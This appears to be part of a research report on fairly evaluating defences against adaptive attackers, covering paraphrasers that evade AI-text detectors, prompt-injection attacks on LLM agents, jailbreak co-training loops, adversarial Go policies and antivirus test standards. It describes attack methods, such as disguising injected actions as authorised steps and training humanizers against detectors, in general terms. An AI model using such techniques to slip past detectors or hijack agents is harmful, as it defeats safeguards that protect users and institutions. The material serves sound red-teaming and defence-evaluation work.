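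Computer-security researchers have long faced similar problems with VirusTotal, a website that runs each submitted file through dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flag it. If only 3 of 65 engines flag a malicious program, that count doesn't show whether a particular company would detect it, because the company may run one of the 3 or none of them. In a study published in 2020, Shuofei Zhu and colleagues tracked the labels that 65 engines gave to more than 14,000 files over a year. They found that some groups of engines were so strongly correlated that researchers should not treat them as independent. The labels also changed over time, so the same file could get a different count later.

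VirusTotal warns against using its results to compare antivirus products, partly because the versions it runs may behave differently from those that customers install. Similarly, the Binoculars detector can give different results when it runs on two GPT-2 models than when it runs on larger ones. Unlike antivirus engines, which companies update constantly, a research detector may stay the same for years, so its scores are easier to repeat but less likely to reflect what an attacker would meet in practice.

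### What a fixed panel is good for

The same stability is a fixed panel's main advantage. Open detectors cost little to run and, unlike private ones, let other researchers test a new attack on the same panel. When Wang and colleagues tested StealthRL, 78.9% of its paraphrases got past the MAGE detector at 1% FPR, compared with 91.1% in the original study. The two studies used different samples of the benchmark, in which MAGE missed only 7.8% and 15.7% of the unaltered texts. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the independent test confirmed that StealthRL greatly weakens MAGE.

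A fixed panel can also refute a claim that an attack works against every detector. One detector that catches most of the attack's output is enough, even if the panel doesn't represent all detectors.

Ranganath and Ramesh acknowledge that they used a single English benchmark, tested no watermarks and did not try defences such as training a detector on the attack. They also accept that StealthRL preserves meaning less well than simpler paraphrasers, and present it as a tool for stress-testing detectors. Wang and colleagues say that BERTScore is an incomplete measure of meaning and recommend adding human assessment.

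A tester who reports panel results in the following form would avoid most of the problems described here.

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Detectors | The version, underlying model and threshold of each, and the date of the test |
| Role in the attack | Whether each detector helped to train the attacker, helped to select it or was held out, and which detectors use similar methods |
| Rates for each detector | The TPR before and after the attack and the FPR at the same threshold, including the FPR on altered human texts if honest writers make the same changes |
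| Joint success | The share of texts that both keep their meaning and pass under a stated rule, such as "no detector flags it", counted text by text |
| Simple baselines | The same results for unaltered texts, plain paraphrases and look-alike letters, with and without cleaning the input |
| Retrained detectors | The TPR and FPR after a defender has trained on some of the attacker's output, measured on new texts |

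Most of these entries need only the scores the tester has already collected, or a few more runs of the same detectors. Retraining takes more work, but a tester with limited resources could retrain just the detector that best withstood the attack, which for StealthRL's panel would be MAGE.

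## When the attacker that tests a defence also trains it

A defender who trains her detector on an attacker's paraphrases has begun a hardening loop. In its simplest form, the loop has four steps:

1. Train an attacker A₀ against the defence D₀.
2. Collect the attacks that succeed.
3. Train the defence on them, which gives a new version, D₁.
4. Attack D₁.

A developer can then return to step 1 with D₁ in place of D₀. Some developers train the attacker and the defender together, so that each keeps learning from the other, and call this co-training or self-play.

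A low success rate at step 4 shows only that the defence now stops the attacker it was retrained on. Suppose a humanizer gets 90% of AI essays past the university's detector, but only 3% after the university retrains the detector on the humanizer's output. If the company then retrains its humanizer against the new detector, it may get 70% of essays through.

### Four tests after hardening

A tester can attack D₁ in four ways, which support different claims.

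| Test | What attacks D₁ | What a low success rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The attacks that A₀ wrote against D₀ | D₁ blocks attacks that the defender already has |
| Frozen attacker | New attacks by A₀, with its parameters unchanged | D₁ also blocks new examples of what A₀ had learned |
| Retrained attacker | A₁, trained against D₁ by the same method as A₀ | D₁ withstands this method at the stated budget |
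| Different attacker | An attacker of another design, such as a search or a person | The robustness is not limited to one kind of attacker |

In a replay, the tester should use attacks that she kept out of the defence's training, since D₁ may have memorised the others. A frozen attacker can still adapt if it receives the defence's responses and revises its text, but it has not been trained against D₁. A different attacker should also be able to adapt to D₁. Otherwise, its attacks are another static set.

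The tester can retrain the attacker by continuing from A₀ or by starting from an earlier or untrained version. Continuing from A₀ saves computation, but the attacker may keep using the kind of attack that D₁ has learned to block. A low success rate is little evidence that D₁ is robust unless the tester has checked that the retrained attacker is strong, for example by planting a weakness in a defence and seeing whether the attacker finds it.

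### The Go experiments

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where the rules determine what an attacker may do and who has won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its parameters.

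The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. Replaying the same attack would have made the repair look perfect, because the rule had made the trick impossible.

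They trained a new attacker against the repaired program by the same method, and it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. KataGo normally looks ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, but the new attacker still won 95.7% of games. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it.

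In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this "cyclic" attack. KataGo's developer had already built the first by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design.

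| Defence | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | 0% | Up to 92% |
| Nine rounds of hardening | A few per cent | 81% at 512 visits (one attacker), 42% at 65,536 (another) |
| Different network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Every defence did well against the earlier attacker but lost most games to a new attacker in at least one setting. More search generally helps the defender, so the last row probably understates how much the attacker gained from retraining.

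Most of the new attackers used variations on the cyclic attack, with rings of other sizes and shapes. People find these about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one variation often didn't carry over to the next. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from an early version of the original that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack. It learned a different attack, which made KataGo give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rules then forbade KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched further. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and a newer cyclic one to the training data, but another cyclic attacker still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

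The nine-round loop also shows how a retrained attacker can mislead a tester. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the new attacker did poorly against the KataGo version it had trained against. If the researchers had stopped at any of these rounds, they might have concluded the hardening had worked. But the final attacker, which trained for longer, beat all the earlier KataGo versions, including those three. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the three weaker attackers got stuck in training.

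### CoER and the finished defender

Researchers have since built similar loops for language models. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model, the defender, to resist prompt injections hidden in the results of its tool calls. The attacker sees what the defender does after one injection and can revise the next. The two first trained together, each facing current and older versions of the other. In a final stage, the defender learned to imitate two stronger models that had completed their tasks safely while versions of the attacker saved during the joint training tried to divert them.

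The main test used an attacker from the co-training, with its parameters frozen. It succeeded in 8 of 3,561 trials, or 0.22%, compared with 41.3% against the original model. The trials were three runs of the same 1,187 cases, so they were not independent. The defender also became more useful, safely completing 76.2% of attacked tasks, up from 39.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested every pairing of six frozen attackers and six frozen defenders. Against the original model, the success rate rose from 38.8% for an untrained attacker to 65.7% for a co-trained one, which shows that the attackers had learned. Against the finished defender, the six attackers succeeded between 0.18% and 0.47% of the time. These rates count only the runs in which the agent reached an injection. But none of the six had trained against the finished defender, because the attackers stopped learning before the final stage.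 The grid therefore extends the frozen-attacker test to more attackers.

A best response is the strongest attacker against one particular defender. Zhang and colleagues say their comparisons with other companies' models are not "defender-specific best-response controls". The attacker in those comparisons succeeded in 0.25% of cases against CoER and 0.84% against GPT-5.4. This attacker had trained against models from CoER's family, so one trained against GPT-5.4 might well do better than 0.84%. Two of the other models compared had also supplied the examples for CoER's final stage.

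Zhang and colleagues kept training a co-trained attacker against the finished defender, which no longer changed. Many studies of such loops don't include a retrained attacker. The attacker's success rate rose from 0.36% to a peak of 0.59%, then fell to between 0.19% and 0.35%. The peak was only seven successes, about three more than at the start. This is better evidence for the defence than the 8 successes in 3,561 trials, but the attacker may have had too few successes to learn from, as Yin and colleagues' standard attacker did against MetaSecAlign. At a success rate of 0.36%, a batch of 128 attempts contains no successes about 63% of the time.

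A different attacker, GPT-5.4, did much better on another benchmark, AgentLAB. It wrote the injections and could revise each failed attack once. The table compares its results with those of the frozen attacker.

| Defender | Frozen co-trained attacker | GPT-5.4 on AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| After co-training | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| After the final stage | 0.2% | 14.1% |

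The final stage almost eliminated the co-trained attacker's successes, but it reduced GPT-5.4's successes only from 150 to 134 of 949 cases, a difference that could be due to chance. AgentLAB also has attack goals that were not in the defender's training, so the results do not show whether the new attacker or the new goals explain the smaller reduction.

### Chatbots and malware detectors

Other studies of such training loops have used weaker final tests. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe AdvGRPO, which trains a jailbreak attacker and a chatbot in alternation. They tested the finished chatbot on four public collections of harmful or adversarial requests. When the chatbot was trained against the larger of two attackers, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. On DAN, it fell only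 from 39.3% to 24.0%.

The requests came from outside the training loop, so the drop is better evidence than one measured by replaying AdvGRPO's own attacks. But the requests are static, and the main results include no attacker retrained against the finished chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that their attacker narrowed to a small set of approaches during training, which they think may explain the weaker result on DAN.

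They also found that the defender tends to dominate if neither side is trained at the start, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. A drop in the attacker's success rate during the training loop can therefore mean the attacker has fallen behind. Giving the attacker a head start made the finished chatbot safer on average, although results varied widely between training runs.

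In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to disguise malicious Android apps by adding pieces of code from harmless ones. They hardened malware detectors with this attacker and, separately, with an older attack called APG, giving both attacks full access to the detector. Detectors hardened with REPLICANT kept both attacks below a 17% success rate. Detectors hardened with APG were more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Testing the APG-hardened detectors only with APG would have missed this weakness.

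McFadden and colleagues next gave the attacker more pieces of code than the defender had used in training, and hardening helped less. This test changes the threat model rather than the attacker's method, and it matters because real attackers can gather new material after a defender has finished training. Testers should also repeat the attacks after routine updates, which can undo the hardening. When the researchers updated a hardened detector with newly labelled apps, it became better at recognising current malware but easier to evade. Keeping adversarial training in the update avoided this loss.

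### OpenAI's own loop

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger loop at OpenAI. The company trained its attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It used attacks from earlier versions of the attacker to train its models from GPT-5.2 onwards, and attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Some of the practice tasks put injections into screenshots of web pages, the kind of input used by an agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. Wallace and colleagues contrast this scale with earlier work, including a 2025 paper on defending Google's Gemini models, in which the attackers were models that were either prompted or trained on narrow goals.

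GPT-Red trained against many defending models at once. In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker trained against a defender that did not learn became better at beating that defender but worse at beating others. This narrowness is not a problem in a retrained-attacker test, where the attacker only has to be good against one finished defence.

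OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 cover several of the four types:

- **Replay.** The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the held-back attacks in every category and 89% in the best one.
- **Frozen attacker.** GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 directly and could revise its attacks after seeing the responses. It succeeded less than 4% of the time.
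- **Human attacks, replayed.** People had written these for a competition in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed. None succeeded, apart from one that the automatic judge had wrongly counted.

The replay figures look worse than the frozen-attacker figure partly because the researchers had selected the strongest attacks for the replay. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the evaluation still lacks a test with an attacker trained against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training stronger attackers and defenders, and they write that robustness "remains far from solved".

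In their self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to block its current strategy, then rose again when it found another. Later versions of the attacker were also better at beating almost every version of the defender. Testing with the old attacker just after one of those falls would have made the defender look much safer than it was.

The 20.0% success rate mentioned earlier, against GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark, allows 15 attempts at each case, whereas GPT-Red's rate is an average over attempts. The 20.0% figure therefore does not show that the attackers on that benchmark were stronger than GPT-Red.

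### Does hardening raise the attacker's costs?

Developers can reply that a defence does not have to be unbeatable to be useful. If each round of hardening means that the next successful attack takes more resources, fewer people will be able to carry one out. Tseng and colleagues accept part of this argument, since their defences increased the compute attackers needed in some settings.

Let C(D, s) be the smallest amount of training with which any permitted attacker reaches a chosen success rate s against defence D. Hardening a defence from D₀ to D₁ has increased the training an attacker needs if C(D₁, s) is greater than C(D₀, s). Testing this requires retraining attackers against both versions and comparing their learning curves, because replays and frozen attackers involve no new training. The training used by one successful attacker is still only an upper bound on C, as another method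 may need less.

The Go results are mixed on this point. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the KataGo version from the end of the nine-round loop. After about 500 days of computation on a single graphics processor, it won more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. At that level of search, the hardening had not increased the computation needed for a successful attack. At 4,096 visits, however, the new attacker won only 4% of games after about 1,400 processor-days and had stopped improving. The hardening had made this way of attacking much harder when KataGo searched further, although the loop's own final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

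In the nine-round loop, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Repairing a known weakness therefore seems to take much less compute than finding one, but whoever builds the defence has to do both. Someone who only wants to beat it needs to find just one weakness that the builder missed. An attack can also be easy to reuse once somebody has found it. A human expert learned to play several of the new Go attacks by hand.

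Hardening may also make the defender somewhat less useful. AdvGRPO's chatbot, when trained with the larger attacker, answered 88.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 99.2%. CoER's defender, however, completed more of its tasks than before.

The university's decision depends on how quickly each side can respond. If the university can retrain its detector in a day and the humanizer company needs a month to catch up, repeated retraining will stop most of the company's customers most of the time, even though every version of the detector eventually fails. If the company needs only an hour, the university gains almost nothing from retraining, even if the new detector does well against last month's humanizer.

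## What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a university wants to know which of two essay detectors, A and B, is harder to beat. A tester could make the attack equal by submitting the same essays, altered to evade detection, to both. Or she could make the effort equal by giving an attacker the same number of queries and the same amount of computation and time to beat each detector. Both comparisons are fair in a sense, but they can give opposite answers.

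Suppose she trains one attacker against A and another against B, on equal budgets, and then runs both attackers on both detectors.

| | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tuned to A | 60% | 10% |
| Attacker tuned to B | 15% | 70% |
| Best attack on each | 60% | 70% |

Testing with only the attacker tuned to A would have made detector B look six times safer than A, while testing with only the one tuned to B would have made A look nearly five times safer than B. When equal effort goes into attacking each detector, A is safer, because the best attack on it succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 70% for B.

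Even that lead could disappear if a student can try both attackers on every essay. At least one attacker would succeed on 60% to 75% of essays against A and 70% to 80% against B, depending on how often both succeed on the same essay.

### Choosing the rule by the question

Equal effort is the right rule for ranking defences. Once the university installs B, attackers can tune their attacks to it, so B's 10% against an attacker tuned to A is weak evidence of how well B will protect the university. Using the same attack on both defences also favours whichever one the attacker wasn't tuned to, because a configuration tuned on one defence is seldom among the best on another.

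To rank attackers fairly, a tester needs to give them the same targets and the same budgets. In the example, 70% against B and 60% against A do not show that the attacker tuned to B is better, because the targets differ. To compare two training methods, the tester would use each to train one attacker against A and another against B, with the same number of queries each time.

Using the same attack on every defence can still be the right test if the threat model rules out tuning the attack to each one. For example, students who buy a humanizer without knowing which detector their university runs can't adapt their essays to that detector. A tester concerned only with such students should run the same humanizers' output through both detectors being compared.

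### Hard cases

In tests by He and colleagues, an AI agent took 4.4 seconds over an ordinary office task without a defence and 43.8 seconds with Data Sentinel. In an hour, an attacker could make about 820 attempts on the undefended agent but only 82 on the defended one. Whether this slowdown should count in Data Sentinel's favour depends on who pays for the computation in the threat model. Someone who plants injections in emails doesn't pay for the agent's processing, so the tester should allow the same number of attempts against each defence and pay for the extra computation herself. A humanizer company that trains against its own copy of a detector does pay for each query, so in that case it is better to allow equal spending. If the tester can't afford enough attempts against a slow defence, she can use fewer test cases for every defence, which makes the results less precise but doesn't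 favour any defence.

**A defence that relies on a secret.** Following the usual rule in security, He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials. Hiding a defence's whole design would be unfair to rivals with published designs, because they would face better-informed attackers. The tester can draw a new secret for each case and let the attacker use part of the normal budget to try to discover it. Sometimes an attack can succeed without the secret. The genetic search run by He and colleagues found a way to make the agent carry out the injected task without disturbing the hidden checks of Data Sentinel and MELON.

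**Attacks written by the defence's designers.** The designers of a defence know its weak points better than anyone, but they have little reason to keep looking after their attacks fail. A successful attack by the designers counts as much as an outsider's, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the defence is robust until someone else has made a comparable effort. Comparing two defences on their own designers' attacks is also unlikely to meet the equal-effort rule, since one team may have spent months on its attack and the other an afternoon.

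Progent is a defence in which a program checks each action an AI agent tries to take against rules about which tools it may use and how. A language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them as the agent reads new material. Progent's designers attacked that model themselves and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

### A protocol for defences outside the model

Progent is an "out-of-band" defence: it restricts an agent's actions from outside the model instead of training the model to recognise malicious text. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for these defences comes mostly from static attack sets. In June 2026 they published a protocol for testing such defences with adaptive attacks.

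| Part | What the protocol specifies |
|---|---|
| Targets | Defences that others can run, such as Progent and CaMeL, on two public benchmarks |
| Attacker's knowledge | The attacker knows the defence and its rules |
| Attacks | Text optimised against the defence; false claims about where data came from; tricking the user into approving an action; searching for indirect leaks |
| Security | Attack success rate, judged by the agent's actions |
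| Usefulness | Tasks completed, compared with an undefended agent, and how often the defence asks the user for approval |
| Overhead | The extra cost of running the defence |

The protocol also states in advance how to interpret the result. If the defences withstand a strong, optimised attack, that supports the claim that they are better than earlier ones, but if they fail, their published figures did not measure security.

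For the first run, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on an agent with seven billion parameters in three of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. They compared AgentDojo's standard attack with a handwritten one that disguises the malicious action as a routine, authorised step so that Progent's rule-writing model will permit it. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
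|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent greatly reduced the standard attack's success, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many language model calls. The agent ignored the injections in the email and calendar tasks even without a defence, so those tasks add nothing to the comparison. Without them, the mean success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

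The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the disguise also made the injection less persuasive to the agent. They could have checked this by running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, but they didn't. A real attacker would choose the better attack for each workplace, which raises the mean from 2.6% to 4.8%. The results varied little between the three runs, but all three used the same attack, so their agreement isn't evidence that a better attack would fail.

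The run covered only part of the protocol. It tested one defence on one benchmark with one attack text, which was not optimised automatically. Narisetty and colleagues chart their 2.6% beside the rates above 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached against other kinds of defence, and they call the contrast only suggestive. Under the rule of equal effort, it can't be used to rank the two kinds of defence, because Nasr and colleagues attacked much harder.

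The choice of tasks can also make a comparison unfair. CaMeL plans the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted material. The comparison by He and colleagues leaves it out because current benchmarks suit one kind of design or the other. In some tasks, an injection can't affect a plan made in advance, so CaMeL wins automatically. Other tasks require the agent to let what it reads guide its actions, which CaMeL's design prevents, so it is bound to score lower on usefulness. A fair benchmark would need tasks in which the agent has to act on untrusted material, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one, and a judge that can distinguish this from obeying an injection.

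### Six attacks on every defence

Also in June 2026, He and colleagues published a study of RETA, a defence they had designed that trains an agent to reason, before each action, about whether the action follows from the user's request. They compared it with seven existing defences on two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three of their six adaptive attacks search for a successful text, and the other three, AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith, train an attacker. Each attack started afresh against every defence with the same settings, so the attack effort was nearly equal across defences.

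The attacks had unequal budgets. RL-Hammer and PISmith could make 80 queries per case, the genetic search 200 and AutoInject 260. On the undefended Qwen model, the genetic search succeeded in 57.5% of cases and PISmith in 25.0%, but this doesn't show that the genetic search is the better method. PISmith learns from its attempts, and 80 queries gave it only five groups of 16, which left it little chance to improve.

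The choice of attack method can change which of two defences looks better, even when the tester runs the method separately against each defence. On Qwen, an attack called TAP, which builds a tree of rewritten injections and prunes the weak ones, beat Data Sentinel in 7.5% of cases and MELON in 27.5%. AutoInject beat Data Sentinel in 42.5% and MELON in 17.5%. He and colleagues therefore compared existing defences by the highest of the six rates for each, although their main results table gives averages.

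| Defence | Qwen, average | Qwen, highest | Llama, average | Llama, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 14.2% | 35.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 27.9% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| MELON | 20.8% | 30.0% | 14.6% | 32.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

The highest attack success rate is closer than the average to what an attacker who can choose between attacks would achieve. On Llama, MetaSecAlign's average is almost as low as RETA's, but the genetic search succeeded against it in 20% of cases.

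Choosing the highest of several measured success rates also introduces an upward bias, because chance partly determines which attack scores highest. Suppose all six attacks have a true success rate of 20% and the tester runs each on 40 independent cases. The highest measured rate will average about 28%. With five attacks on 420 cases each, it would average about 22%. He and colleagues used 40 cases for the adaptive attacks and 420 for five fixed ones, so this bias could explain some of the increase they report from fixed to adaptive attacks. The bias is probably smaller than in the example, because all the attacks ran on the same cases and tended to succeed on the same easy ones. A tester can avoid this bias by picking the strongest attack on one set of cases and measuring its success rate on another.

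The choice of the 40 vulnerable cases may favour RETA. He and colleagues took ten from each of AgentDojo's four workplaces, selecting cases where at least one of six simple fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended agent. RETA's training began from the same six attacks, so the selected cases may over-represent weaknesses that this training addressed.

Because of how the subset was selected, trying the six fixed attacks in turn on the undefended agent would have broken every case in it. The best adaptive attack broke only 57.5% of the cases on Qwen and 35.0% on Llama. The adaptive attacks were therefore weaker than they could have been, which makes RETA's low rates less impressive than they look.

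### Fairness to the defender

A defence can also lose a comparison because the tester ran it badly. Narisetty and colleagues used Progent's default settings but had the small seven-billion-parameter model write its rules, while Progent's designers had used GPT-4o. A weaker model might be easier to deceive, or it might write rules so strict that the agent can't finish its work. Testers should start from the designers' code and recommended settings, check that they can reproduce the published no-attack results, and explain any changes they make.

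An evaluator can ask a defence's designers to check her set-up before she publishes, because they may spot a mistake in it that she would otherwise take for a weakness in the defence. They should not be able to block the results or repair the defence against her particular attacks before she scores it. If they release a repaired version, she can test it as a new defence, with a newly trained attacker.

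A fair comparison also reports how each defence affects how well the agent does its users' tasks and how much text it processes. Under the adaptive attacks on Qwen, the agent completed 55.8% of its users' tasks with RETA and 69.2% with MetaSecAlign. Without an attack, it completed 60.8% and 64.9%, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. RETA also made the agent process nearly twice as much text on the email and calendar tasks. RETA was more secure in these tests, but a company whose agents are rarely attacked might reasonably prefer MetaSecAlign.

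### The antivirus industry's rules

Antivirus companies have argued for years over whether tests treat their products fairly. Their trade body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), turned those arguments into a written procedure. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out duties for testers and for the companies, called vendors, whose products they test. Version 1.2 works as follows:

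1. **Notice.** The tester sends every vendor a test plan between two months and five working days before the test starts. It covers the purpose, method, scoring, product settings and source of the malware samples.
2. **Disclosure by vendors.** A vendor may become a "participant", at no extra charge. It must then disclose conflicts of interest, any feature that interferes with testing, and any important difference between the product it submits and the one it sells.
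3. **The test.** Vendors may issue routine updates but must not alter a product in order to affect the result. The tester must treat all products equally, whoever paid for the test. Participants can audit how the tester configured their products.
4. **Comment.** Participants can comment on the test and their own results. AMTSO publishes the comments, and the tester may reply once to each.
5. **Disclosure by the tester.** The report states who funded the test, any conflicts of interest, the exact product versions and how the tester obtained them.

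If a result looks badly wrong, such as a detection rate that falls from 90% to zero in a month, the tester must try to contact the vendor before calling the product defective. A vendor can ask to stay out of a test, but the tester may include its product anyway, which stops companies from avoiding tests they expect to fail.

The procedure is still in use. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records a test of eight products by the laboratory MRG Effitas. It gave notice on 20 May, started the test on 26 May and published the results on 24 August, and a final round of comments ran until 1 September. AMTSO confirmed that the test complied with version 1.3 of the standard, although six days' notice, including a weekend, is less than version 1.2 required.

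Few vendors use the rights they are offered. Only two of the eight became participants in that test, and AMTSO's *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2024 (series)* lists 5 participants among 24 vendors. The others may have dealt with the laboratories in other ways, but under version 1.2, a vendor that declines to participate can comment officially only on its reasons for declining.

Compliance with the standard shows that a test followed the procedure, but AMTSO states that compliance doesn't guarantee accurate results. An AMTSO review team concluded that one test would have been more accurate if the laboratory had followed a draft of the standard, but AMTSO was judging its own rules. Ten of the fifteen people who drafted version 1.2 worked for security vendors. The standard also lets testers charge vendors for previews of the results and for the chance to dispute them, provided that the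 testers disclose this, so a richer vendor may get more errors corrected.

In a test with learned attackers, the notice given to the defender beforehand should state the threat model, the budget and the defence's settings but not the attacks, because the defender could train on them. The defence should also stay the same while the attacker trains. If a routine update arrives halfway through, the attacker will have learned to beat a version that is no longer in use, and a low success rate could be due to the timing of the update.

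### Who should do the attacking

AMTSO defines a conflict of interest as a situation that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. By this definition, conflicts are common in research on AI defences. RETA's designers, He and colleagues, tested it against its rivals and chose the cases and the attack budgets themselves. Narisetty and colleagues had no part in designing Progent, but they work for LaunchSafe, which is building its security tools on the same kind of defence. They disclose this and call their results preliminary. Attack specialists have the opposite incentive, because breaking a defence makes a better paper than failing to break it.

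Outside attackers may not put equal effort into each defence. If a sponsor offers the same prize for breaking each of two detectors, most competitors may work on the one that looks easier, and the other will survive partly because few people tried to break it. Assigning attackers to detectors at random and paying them for a fixed number of hours would avoid this.

A cheaper arrangement is for the designers of detectors A and B to attack each other's detector, with equal budgets and full knowledge of its design. Each team wants the other's detector to fail, so a low attack success rate is more convincing than one from a team attacking its own work. The teams may differ in skill, so the tester should also run a common set of automated attacks, tuned separately to each detector. Someone from neither team should judge which attacks succeeded.

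## What others need to repeat the test

Suppose a tester reports that her trained attacker gets only 10% of AI essays past a detector. Another team can check her result in four ways:

- **Rescoring.** They run the saved paraphrases through the detector and the judge again.
- **Resampling.** They have the same trained attacker write new paraphrases.
- **Retraining.** They train another attacker by her method.
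- **A new attacker.** They test her claim about the detector with an attack of their own design.

Rescoring can expose a wrong threshold, a faulty judge, a mistake in counting or an attack that broke the rules. In 2024, researchers published an attack on an image defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", then found that a bug had let them change the images ten times as much as the defence's threat model allowed. Anyone with the saved images could have caught this by comparing them with the originals. The corrected attack still cut the defence's accuracy on one set of small photographs from 62% to 11% (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*).

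Resampling shows how much the result depended on the particular paraphrases the attacker wrote, while retraining shows whether it depended on an unusually good or bad training run or on a setting the tester forgot to report.

A new attacker can reveal faults that the other checks would reproduce. Rerunning the original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" would probably have confirmed the 62%, because the attack was too weak. Shared code can also spread an error. SA-Reg, one of the defences in the robot study, trains a robot while a search looks for the most disruptive change to its sensor readings. Andam and colleagues found that SA-Reg's original code made the search's random noise too small early in training, when the search depends on noise to leave its starting point. Most later researchers built on that code, so their code had the same bug.

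### StealthRL's three runs

Ranganath and Ramesh ran StealthRL, their trained paraphraser, three times on all 14,656 AI texts in their test. The mean TPR at 1% FPR was 0.024, 0.025 and 0.024, which they summarise as 0.024 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The three runs used the same trained model, prompt and thresholds, and differed only in the random seed that affects the wording. The 0.001 therefore measures sampling noise, not how much results would vary if the model were trained again.

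Sampling noise must be small with so many texts. MAGE, the only one of the four detectors to catch more than a few paraphrases, caught about 9%. Chance alone would then give its rate a standard deviation of at most 0.0024, and the measured value was 0.002. Averaging MAGE's rate with those of the other three detectors, which caught almost nothing, divides the standard deviation by about four.

The paper contains one hint about how much results vary between training runs. While choosing a version of StealthRL, Ranganath and Ramesh also tested a "replicate" of the one they selected. On 1,000 AI texts, three detectors caught an average of 6.3% of the replicate's paraphrases and 5.0% of the selected version's. They don't say whether the replicate came from a separate training run. Even if it did, the gap could be due to chance, and two runs would be too few to estimate the variation.

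If a tester trains K attackers and samples J times from each, the variance of her average result is

σ_T²/K + σ_S²/(KJ),

where σ_T is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_S is the standard deviation between samples from one attacker. StealthRL's main test had K = 1 and J = 3. More samples from the same attacker would shrink only the second term, which was already tiny. A tester with a large test set should therefore train several attackers and sample once from each, then resample one of them to measure σ_S.

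Suppose a researcher trains five attackers, which get 30%, 40%, 55%, 58% and 62% of essays past the detector, and that resampling one attacker changes its rate by about one percentage point. She should report all five rates, their mean of 49%, the standard deviation of about 13 points between training runs and the 1 point from resampling. The 62% is the best evidence of how vulnerable the detector is. The 30% shows that another team could get a low rate from a single attacker without contradicting her result.

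### The record

Each kind of repetition needs different material.

| Repetition | What the tester should keep |
|---|---|
| Rescoring | The original texts and the attacks; the defence's response and the outcome for every attempt; the exact versions of the defence and judge; the thresholds and the human texts that set them |
| Resampling | The trained attacker; its prompt and sampling settings; the test cases and attempts per case; the random seeds |
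| Retraining | The training code and software versions; the training, selection and test data; the range of settings searched; every run, including failures; the queries and computation used |
| A new attacker | The threat model, budget and success condition; the test cases; a working copy of the defence |

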